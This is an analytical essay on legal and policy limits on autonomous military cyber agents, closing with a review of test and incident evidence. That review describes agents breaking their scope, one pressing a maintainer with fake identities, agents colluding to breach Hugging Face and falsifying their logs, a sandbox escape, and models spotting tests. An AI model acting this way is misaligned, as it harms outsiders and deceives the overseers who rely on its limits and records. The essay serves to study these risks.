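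An agent that found State B's supply database and wiped it would seem to fit that definition. But the 2023 text of the Department of Defense directive expressly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the exclusion as still in force. The directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so a narrow idea of force does not explain the exclusion. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2023 that it does not apply to the CIA, and urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

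The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the new definition should cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update, although he agrees that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. Neither change would necessarily help with cyber agents, because a broader definition of a weapon makes no difference to them while the exclusion remains.

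Cyber tools are still subject to the law of armed conflict, rules of engagement and legal review. In July 2026, the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, also reissued its testing rules for these tools as Instruction 3600.03, *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026). The instruction requires the armed services to test cyber tools before using them. It covers tools for attack and for getting into networks, and expressly includes code that uses AI to decide how to cause an attack effect.

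Testers work from a standard list of about 25 subjects, including reliability, command and control, misuse and collateral damage. They also estimate how easily an outsider could take over the tool and whether investigators could trace it to its source. Before they finalise a test plan, they must look for possible interactions with critical infrastructure and nuclear weapons systems. Evaluators must record the conditions in which the tool would fail and keep evaluating it in use. Developers must report changes to the tool or its target environment so that officials can decide whether to test it again. These requirements are useful for an agent that may behave differently on each new network.

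The instruction does not apply to the National Security Agency's signals intelligence tools or, generally, to activities under separate intelligence laws. These exclusions allow the problem that troubled weapons reviewers, in which an agent sent to spy turns out to be capable of sabotage.

It also excludes unmodified public software and the "tactics, techniques, and procedures" that people use with it. An operator might combine a publicly available model with a new written instruction and argue that neither part needs testing. The better reading is that the combination needs testing because it uses AI to cause an attack effect, but the Pentagon could settle the question by stating this explicitly.

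The third limit is that, in an emergency, a combatant commander (one of the senior officers who run US military operations) may waive some of the tests, but not all. For operations under US Cyber Command's authority, the head of that command decides. The standard request form allows a commander to ask for a waiver of unlimited length. Officials must still complete the missing tests later and report on how the waiver was used, but an agent could do damage before then.

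Even full testing would not replace the human judgement that Directive 3000.09 requires. The instruction is meant to give commanders confidence that a tool works as designed, and its list does not cover how much judgement the tool must leave to people. A thoroughly tested agent could therefore be designed to attack without live human control. The public testing rules do not require such control, though classified orders may.

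### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme falls into this gap. Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, wants agents that can "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise targets, according to documents Biddle obtained. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely, or deleting something from it. A set of answers for potential contractors describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

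Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarises Biddle's account of the software, which would move between devices on foreign networks, including isolated networks and cloud systems, send little back to the Army, and remove itself after finishing. In a hypothetical example from a presentation to vendors in June, the software reaches a laptop and makes copies of itself for a tablet and two other computers on the same network.

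Self-copying and infrequent reporting conflict with the limits that engineers and lawyers have proposed, and an agent that removes itself could erase the evidence of its mistakes. These features do not in themselves make the programme unlawful, but they mean the Army would have to rely heavily on what it established before launch.

Under the leaked documents, the Army would be able to set "predefined triggers" that determine what the agents attack and where. But the software must also be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior" and "must operate with minimal human oversight". The second phrase also appears on a public web page about the programme, so it does not depend on the leak. It is unusual for a specification to require minimal oversight without stating which decisions people must keep.

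The US Army has picked a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE but has not announced who made it. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on the records of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the competition with the Army. Companies submitted 65 papers, five companies presented their ideas in early October, and the assessors chose one on 8 October. The centre said that a contract would follow, but has not named the company. This is consistent with Bot Mutiny's observation that Biddle's report named no selected vendor.

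The June slides gave a target date of around 23 November for a prototype, about six months after work began. A company chosen in October would have been very unlikely to meet that date, and there is no public sign that the Army has received a prototype. Because outsiders cannot yet judge the system itself, ECHOTRIBBLE is best understood as evidence of what the Army wants.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous" because of the known ways current AI fails. He pointed out that AI systems have knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets. Krueger founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so his objection goes well beyond this programme, but his evidence about unintended targets is directly relevant, and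 the break-ins of 2026 support it. He also mentioned simulations in which AI systems were willing to kill to achieve their goals, but these are weaker evidence of how an agent would behave in a real military network.

Bot Mutiny also reports narrower criticisms from two other experts. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, accepted that an agent might well hit its target but worried that it could cause harm on the way, for example by disabling an American water utility where an adversary had hidden its control servers. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thought that current public AI lacks the background knowledge a soldier uses to recognise when an action is a bad idea. He saw a real chance of unintended behaviour if the controls around the model are poorly built. Unlike Krueger's criticism, his leaves open the possibility that good controls would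 be enough.

Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about safeguards, but its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, has described human oversight of the agents it already uses. In August 2026, TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* quoted him as saying that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". In October he said that all work was still "human-in-the-loop". *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reported that agents check in with people daily and that a governance board inside the command decides which tasks the agents may do unsupervised. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* makes the same board responsible for deploying AI effectively and for ethics and compliance.

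DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reported that the agents first worked in an isolated test environment and later moved onto the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Eubank said that none had so far strayed, and that the command was considering how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" as the agents improved.

This is a sensible way to introduce new technology on a network that the Army owns and can monitor. But Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a daily check-in would cover about three months of a person's work. A reviewer could examine only a small part of it, so human oversight might become much less thorough even if the check-ins continued.

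Eubank's statements do not contradict the ECHOTRIBBLE documents, because he was describing current practice and the documents set requirements for a tool that does not yet exist. However, good behaviour on the Army's own network does not prove that an agent is ready for an adversary's. The command can stop an agent and inspect its work on the Army's network, but it would often be unable to reach an ECHOTRIBBLE agent in an isolated foreign network.

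### Legislatures and the decision to risk war

Congress has had little part in these choices. In 2020, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued that cyber autonomy would further weaken legislatures' control over decisions that risk war, in which the US Congress and the British Parliament were already struggling to keep a role. Large military deployments need money and public support, so a government has to win over legislators. It does not have to do so for smaller, more secret operations, including those in cyberspace, and legislators often hear about them only afterwards. Deeks feared that autonomous tools could bring two states into serious tension or even armed conflict without advance notice.

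American law may not give Congress timely oversight of autonomous cyber operations. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending armed forces into hostilities, and must normally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. Congress wrote the resolution with troops in mind, and software on a foreign server does not clearly count as "armed forces". A separate law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, but that notice may come too late in a fast automated exchange.

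Secrecy causes much of this problem, and secret operations run entirely by people also escape legislators' attention. Autonomy adds a difficulty that faster notification cannot solve, because if software determines when to strike back, there may be no separate decision on which to consult ministers, let alone legislators. The important decision is then the earlier one to adopt the system and set its limits.

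That earlier decision gives a legislature more time than it would have in a crisis. Congress could refuse to fund agents that strike back automatically inside other states, or demand to know how much human oversight ECHOTRIBBLE will have. Some of this information can already reach Congress, because the Pentagon's director of operational testing must give it assessments of the cyber tools on a special oversight list. Under Department of War rules, however, the annual reports on waivers go only to officials inside the Pentagon. Giving the relevant committees those reports would be a small change, and would let them see which untested tools commanders had used.

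### Private companies in American cyber operations

Private companies supply much of the technology that governments need for cyber operations, and some want to conduct operations themselves. In October 2025, Dartmouth's Institute for Security, Technology and Society brought together thirty experts from government, industry, academia and venture capital to discuss the subject. They defined offensive work broadly to include building tools and gaining access as well as causing effects. They found that the United States had no coherent public framework for such work, and that law and policy would have to change if the government wanted more help from companies. The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States Part I Operations* (2026) proposed defensive and offensive campaigns with roles for both government and companies.

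The White House memorandum of August 2026 created part of that framework. According to CEPA, a research institute on European and American policy, the memorandum allows vetted companies to carry out specified surveillance of foreign criminal organisations. Every operation needs written approval from the government. A company that breaks into computers without that approval may still face prosecution under American computer crime law.

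CEPA supports the arrangement because it lets the government use private skills while keeping authority and accountability public. Written approval helps with accountability because it identifies an official who made the decision and would make it hard for the United States to deny responsibility for the company's conduct. But it does not make the operation lawful abroad, where another state may still consider the intrusion a violation of its sovereignty.

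Approving an operation is also different from approving each action within it. Suppose an official lets a company monitor a criminal group's server, and the company's agent discovers that the group has moved its files to a machine shared with a clinic and follows them there. The company might claim that this was part of the approved operation, although the official never considered the clinic. The approval would protect outsiders better if it listed the permitted systems, set an expiry date and required the company to return for permission before going further. In Just Security's analysis of these partnerships, Theo Bearman argues that government and industry must work together on safeguards if the United States is to lead in AI cyber operations. Such limits on an approval would be a good place to start, because a company can build them into the software and an official can check the logs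 to see whether the agent stayed within them.

### Limits set by model suppliers

A company that supplies an AI model can restrict what its customers do with it, usually through a usage policy that binds them by contract. The company can enforce the policy by refusing requests or closing accounts. Suppliers sometimes treat governments differently. In 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but said that its restrictions on weapons and "malicious cyber operations" still applied. It is unclear whether "malicious" covers an operation that a government has lawfully authorised. Suppliers should state directly whether they forbid all offensive use or permit some of it.

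Suppliers can also decide who gets a model. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and first gave access to organisations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. In June it added 150 organisations in fifteen countries, as Csernatoni and Pawlak report. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before similar abilities became widely available. Restricting access limits misuse more reliably than a policy does, because people without access cannot break the rules. The advantage is temporary, however, because competitors develop similar models and some release them for anyone to download.

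Suppliers also need a way to decide which models are dangerous enough to restrict. Researchers writing in Just Security describe a class of highly autonomous agents that could carry out an operation now requiring tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least a million dollars. That level of capability could serve as the threshold for the strictest controls, but they would then apply late, since a much less capable agent could still destroy a clinic's records.

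Restrictions also hinder defenders, who often need to ask a model the same questions as attackers. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* gives the example of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company that OpenAI's agents broke into. When its staff tried to use Claude to analyse the intrusion, they ran into safeguards designed to prevent cyber misuse. Suppliers can reduce the problem by verifying defenders in advance, but a small organisation under attack may not have been verified.

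Governments can override a supplier's choices in either direction. Csernatoni and Pawlak reported in July 2026 that an American export-control order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically separate out these users, so the order in effect disabled the models for all customers. The shutdown was evidently temporary, since Epoch AI, a research group, reported the release of a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. Unlike a usage policy, an export-control order binds the supplier by law, and the government can impose it without any customer's agreement.

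The Pentagon has also tried to stop a supplier from limiting military use. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, which The Next Web published in October 2026, the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials can use to keep a supplier out of defence work.

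The government argues that Anthropic could influence how its models behave after the armed forces had come to depend on them, and that this is a security risk. Two of three appeals judges accepted that argument on 25 September 2026 and upheld the supply chain risk designation. Anthropic argues that the government was punishing it for its public position. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reported that the appeals ruling still stood mid-month.

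Anthropic asked for assurances on two subjects, neither of which was offensive cyber use. A broad definition of "autonomous weapons" might include a destructive cyber agent, but the Pentagon's directive treats cyber capabilities separately. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a supplier may forbid the use of its models in offensive cyber operations. The majority's reasoning could still matter, because any company that can technically enforce a ban on cyber attacks has the influence over its model that the judges considered a risk.

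The two positions reflect a practical conflict. Commanders have good reason to worry that a supplier might change or withdraw an agent's model during an operation. But suppliers can restrain customers, including hostile intelligence services, only because they keep some control after the sale. Armed forces can protect themselves by running a fixed copy of a model on their own machines, but the supplier then has only their contractual promise to follow its policy and cannot check whether they keep it.

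### Europe's gap

European governments have less influence over these decisions than the United States does, although their networks face the same agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that Europe's cyber security rules were designed for human attackers, identifiable operators and attacks that proceed in stages. Autonomous agents can work continuously and at a scale the rules were not designed for. Access to the strongest models for defence also depends on American companies and, as the export-control order showed, on the American government. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to monitor agents in real time, invest in AI defences and reduce its dependence on American models.

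These three recommendations are non-binding and mainly about protecting Europe, so they would do little to limit what a European army did with its own agents. The EU AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does require suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those from offensive cyber abilities, and the European Commission can fine suppliers that fail to do so. The Act can therefore make a model safer before an army obtains it. Once the army builds the model into a purely military agent, any further limits have to come from national law and the law of armed conflict.

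European states that depend on American suppliers have an incentive to develop their own models for defence, which the US government could not switch off. But a state that develops its own model also loses an outside company that might refuse an unlawful use. It would need to replace the supplier's limits with its own, and EU law does not require this for military systems.

### The United Nations processes

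The UN talks on autonomous weapons produced an agreed report in September 2026, but have so far led to no binding rule or mandate to negotiate a treaty. The report may influence how governments interpret existing treaties, which still bind the states that have joined them.

It is also doubtful whether the talks cover software that acts only in computer networks. The drafts described an autonomous weapon as a combination of one or more weapons and technological components that can select and engage a target without human intervention. A cyber agent could fit this description if a state regards malicious code as a weapon, but some lawyers and governments treat such code as a method of warfare. Delegates said almost nothing about cyber agents. A government that wants to exclude them can cite this, and it is difficult to argue from the drafting record that states meant to include them.

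A separate UN process deals with state behaviour in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which all UN member states later endorsed. In July 2025 states agreed to establish a permanent forum, called the Global Mechanism, to continue the discussions from 2026. This process clearly covers cyber operations, but it cannot punish anyone, and it works by consensus, so one government can block a stronger rule.

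The wording of the norms also suits human operators better than agents. One norm says that states should not conduct cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" in breach of their legal obligations. If a state's agent disabled a water utility on the way to another target, the state could say that it had not intended the damage. States could address this by extending the norm to damage that they should have expected, as Australia and New Zealand already do when they describe the use of force.

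*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* credits the UN with addressing several gaps and says smaller groups of like-minded states can usefully develop norms and safeguards. But it expects limited results while the leading powers in AI and cyber operations are unwilling to accept meaningful constraints on their capabilities. ECHOTRIBBLE and the reported Russian use of agents in Ukraine support that judgement. Agreements among smaller groups could still help if they changed how members test and share agents, though they would not restrain states outside them.

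### The duty to ensure respect for the law

Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which also supports the case for weapons review, already binds every state. Its duty to "ensure respect" extends beyond a state's own forces and obliges the state to use its influence over others. This matters when companies operate agents or when one state gives an agent to another.

The duty is strongest for people under the state's own authority. A government that authorises a company to use an agent in an armed conflict must take reasonable steps to make the company follow the law. It could require training and legal advice, set limits on the agent, inspect the logs and punish violations. The duty can also cover some companies that a state supports but does not control, because it applies without proof that the company's conduct is legally the state's own.

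Governments disagree about how far the duty extends to other states' conduct. The ICRC maintains that a state must not help another violate the law and must do what it reasonably can to prevent violations. The United States accepts that it must not encourage violations but denies a general legal duty to make other states comply. The International Court of Justice supported at least the narrower rule in *Nicaragua*, when it found that the United States had encouraged unlawful acts by giving the contra rebels a manual on guerrilla operations. In a 2024 order on German arms exports to Israel, the court also reminded all states of their duties when they transfer weapons to a party to a conflict.

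On either view, a state should stop supplying a cyber agent to an ally once it knows the ally is using the agent against hospitals. On the ICRC's view, it should also assess the ally's record beforehand and attach conditions to the transfer. Those conditions can be easier to enforce for software than for a rifle. A supplying state that hosts the model can see some of what the agent does and withdraw access after a violation. It loses most of that influence if it hands over a complete copy, so it should be more confident about the recipient before doing so.

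Agreements on arms transfers are less useful for controlling AI agents. The Arms Trade Treaty binds its parties, but it covers conventional arms such as tanks, missiles and rifles and does not list software agents. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty states coordinate export controls, covers some software designed to create or control intrusion tools, but it is voluntary and each government decides which exports to license. A general-purpose model may also fall outside controls written for specially designed products, even if a customer can turn it into an intrusion tool with an ordinary instruction.

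The Article 1 duty is enforced mainly by other governments, which can protest, stop their own transfers or occasionally bring a court case, but they first have to find out that a transfer took place. States rarely announce that they have given an ally a cyber tool, and sending an agent involves no physical shipment that an inspector could count. A legislature or supplier inside the exporting state may therefore be better placed than a foreign government to notice a violation and press for the transfers to end.

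## What tests and incidents show about whether the limits hold

Knowing how often the agent breaks its limits could help a legislature or supplier judge a transfer. The most useful public evidence dates from 2026 and comes from AI companies, independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). None of it comes from a military operation, and some of it exists only because a test went wrong.

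### What a test would have to measure

State A would want four measurements before it let its agent near the shared data centre:

1. How often the agent takes an out-of-scope action, meaning an action against a system, or of a kind, that nobody authorised. Testers should count attempts as well as successes, because strong defences on the test network can hide a dangerous agent.
2. How often it correctly refuses an unlawful target. Testers could run the same task twice, once with the army using the database and once with a food wholesaler using it. They would have to count wrongful refusals too, since an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
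3. How quickly and completely it obeys a stop order, including whether any programs it has started also stop.
4. Whether it leaves a record from which investigators can reconstruct events without relying on the agent's own account.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. State A needs a high degree of monitorability because it may have to reconstruct ten days of activity from whatever evidence survives.

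All four measurements also require tasks that are hard to complete within the limits. An agent that can reach its goal by permitted means has no need to break the limits, so an easy test provides little evidence of whether they hold.

### Written scope under pressure

Organisations hire penetration testers to find weaknesses by breaking in, and normally agree beforehand which systems the testers may touch. AI agents can be given similar limits in their instructions. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test on a live university network in which the agents' instructions listed the permitted address ranges and prohibited them from accessing or testing anything else. Such an instruction restrains an agent only if the model still follows it when it finds no permitted way to complete its task.

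*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) has 30 security tasks in which an agent can reach the objective only by going outside the scope. Each task has two versions with the same environment and objective. One states no scope and measures whether the model can do the task at all. The other adds a written scope, so the right response is to stop without reaching the objective. Across eight models, success without a scope ranged from 12.2 to 81.1 per cent, and adherence to the scope from 34.4 to 86.7 per cent.

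These figures probably overstate how often agents break scope in routine work, because every task was a dead end. But State A's agent could easily reach a dead end if the army's machines were well defended and the clinic's were not.

The violations were also hard to count. Caldwell used an AI judge, which found 331 violations that programmed checks had missed. A blind audit showed that the judge had caught all 36 violations examined. If those 36 were a random sample, the judge could still be missing up to about 8 per cent of violations. An armed force that relied on programmed checks alone might approve an agent based on a serious undercount.

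UK AISI found a similar problem in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge in July 2026, with seven models, open internet access and the suppliers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

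UK AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had misconfigured some runs, which led the agents to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. Neither fact fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The institute's researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to investigate how common such behaviour was (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Each scenario gave the model an authorised target and a history of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead.

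| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | What complicates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | When it held back, the main reason was a practical obstacle |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | In 89% of runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | It often ran out of working memory, so longer tests might give a higher rate |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | In 24% of runs it stated that the results were fabricated |
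| Opus 5 | 1% | When it held back, it mainly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | It suspected a test of its alignment much more often than Mythos 5 did |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | It also suspected such a test much more often than Mythos 5 did |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | When it held back, the main reason was a practical obstacle |

The two scores of zero have different meanings. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable version with the same tendencies might go ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attack more often. A commander who chose an agent for its clean record would need to know whether it respected the limit or lacked the skill to break it.

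### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

Researchers can test a model's legal knowledge by describing a target and asking whether an attack on it would be lawful. Järviniemi and colleagues' other main experiment gives reason to doubt that the answers would predict what the model does as an agent.

The researchers returned to the point in the July incident where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. The model was working from a summary of its earlier progress. To that summary they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue in a simulation.

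After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

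A model might therefore correctly explain that a wholesaler's database is a civilian object and still wipe it on the eighth day of a difficult mission. The law of armed conflict also requires more of an agent than these tests did, because an agent can keep to a list of permitted machines without assessing military advantage or civilian harm. Caldwell and UK AISI measured whether agents stayed within a boundary set by a client or examiner, and neither study reports how often agents correctly refuse unlawful targets. Armed forces have little reason to trust agents that often cross such boundaries to judge whether a target is lawful.

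The researchers also added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 samples and continued in three. This is some evidence about stop orders, but the sample is so small that the true rate of disobedience could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The instruction also appeared in the model's notes, whereas a real order would normally come directly from an operator and might carry more weight.

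Mythos 5's explanations suggest why an instruction can fail. They repeatedly included the claim that the maintainer was a simulated character, partly on the grounds that the project contained a file of guidance for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably comes from training that rewards finishing the task, though they lacked the training data to confirm this.

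An order to stop in case of doubt will not work if the agent treats every ambiguous sign as support for its mission, because it will never register any doubt. Such an agent also reverses the legal presumption of civilian use. Testers should therefore include targets with conflicting evidence and check the agent's reasons as well as its final choice.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's tests produced a much larger failure in the same month. The company ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which agents must exploit a specified software flaw. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. They exchanged more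 than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and most of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as written. They had already obtained the answers by cheating, but believed an automated scorer would reject answers found in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its version of the scorer did not check how agents had found an answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

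The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Some private test material ended up in a public dataset. Other agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data.

METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their tasks and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

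If an armed force runs many agents that accept instructions from one another, one agent's mistake can become an order to the rest, and an opposing state might be able to insert its own orders. Each agent would need a reliable way to verify that an instruction came from someone with authority. Testers would also have to examine agents in groups, because an agent that behaves well alone may not do so among hundreds of others.

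Some agents did refuse. A few left the message board after recognising what the others were doing, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Most of the agents ran the same model but made different choices, so a handful of runs is not enough to judge a model by.

### Stopping the agents and reconstructing events

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. In a war, State A might similarly learn from State B that its own agent had hit the clinic.

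OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance. The company had also left its usual safeguards out of these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It found too that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with its public product's software and standing instructions.

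Those results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself after improving its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and the next failure may look different. The company now expects staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible rule for computers the operator owns. UK AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its own alert, although the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Both organisations could shut down the machines without the agents' cooperation. State A could do the same if it ran the model on its own servers, but not if it had sent the whole agent into a closed network.

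METR's work also shows how much effort a reconstruction can take. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the agents' written reasoning, and believed these covered a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Three people could not read so much material, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

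The agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records, usually to test whether they could deceive the scorer. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. In the UK AISI incident, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Asking agents afterwards does not solve the problem, because models rarely admitted cheating on the institute's cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

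Records that an agent can alter are poor evidence of its conduct. Investigators need a separate record that the agent cannot access, such as a log of every command that leaves State A's servers. When an agent works alone inside State B's network, no such record exists unless State B's defenders happen to keep one.

### Better results and suspicion of tests

Attempted deliveries in the 100 simulated scenarios fell from 60 per cent with Mythos 5 to almost none with Anthropic's later models. But Anthropic reported that an outside tester saw one of these later models, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity.

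Testers cannot tell how much of the improvement would persist outside the laboratory. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not establish whether the newer models had become better behaved or just better at recognising tests. Tests of unreleased models also suggest that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

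A low violation rate in tests cannot by itself show whether a model always respects its limits or does so only when it thinks someone is checking. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs and keeps to its limits in all of them, but breaks them in two of the other four. The testers would report a violation rate of 2 per cent. If the model never suspected a test during real operations, its rate there would be 50 per cent. Nobody has shown that any of the newer models behaves like this. A model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it, and may act the same way whether or not it suspects one.

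Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, warned that a model able to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless until it was deployed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models, but the models could tell tests from real use, so the result may not show how they would behave outside a test. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

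A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model may attack targets more freely when it classifies them as fake. This may have happened with GPT-6 Astra, which attempted an attack in 32 per cent of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios. The researchers still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. The July incident supports that recommendation, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them.

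Armed forces have particular reason to worry about that mistake, because they prepare agents on simulated networks of invented organisations, and State B may fill its real network with decoys. An agent that has learned to expect exercises could mistake the clinic for part of one. Its operators should therefore forbid it to treat a target as fake unless a person has confirmed this, and should test whether it follows that rule.

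### Small error rates over long missions

Even an accurate test result can make an agent seem safer than it is if it gives the risk per step, because a mission may involve hundreds of steps. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking an out-of-scope action at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 500 steps, the chance of at least one such action is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. At 0.01 per cent per step, the risk would be about 5 per cent.

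Testers need many trials to show that an agent rarely violates its limits. If the true violation rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A team that sees none in 300 trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. It would need about 3,000 trials without a violation to lower that upper bound to 0.1 per cent.

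It also matters whether the team tested 300 single steps or 300 complete missions of 500 steps each. A true violation rate of 1 per cent per step would make a violation almost certain over 500 steps, while 1 per cent per mission would mean a violation in one mission out of a hundred. Testing 300 missions would take 150,000 steps, which would be slow and expensive on a realistic network, and the team might have to start again when the supplier replaced the model.

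The assumption that steps are independent is unrealistic, because an agent that starts breaking into an outside company will probably take many bad steps in a row. Suppose one mission in a hundred contains 50 out-of-scope actions and the other 99 contain none. With 500 steps per mission, the average is still 0.1 per cent per step, but only 1 per cent of missions include a violation, rather than the 39 per cent expected if steps were independent. The rare failure is much worse, however, and testers who sampled separate steps from easy missions might never see it.

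Errors can also be linked across agents. A calculation that treated OpenAI's agents as independent would have given almost no chance of 700 joining the same attack. They joined because they shared a model, a frustrating task and a means of communication. If State A deployed 100 copies of one agent, it would have to plan for the possibility that all of them would make the same mistake at once.

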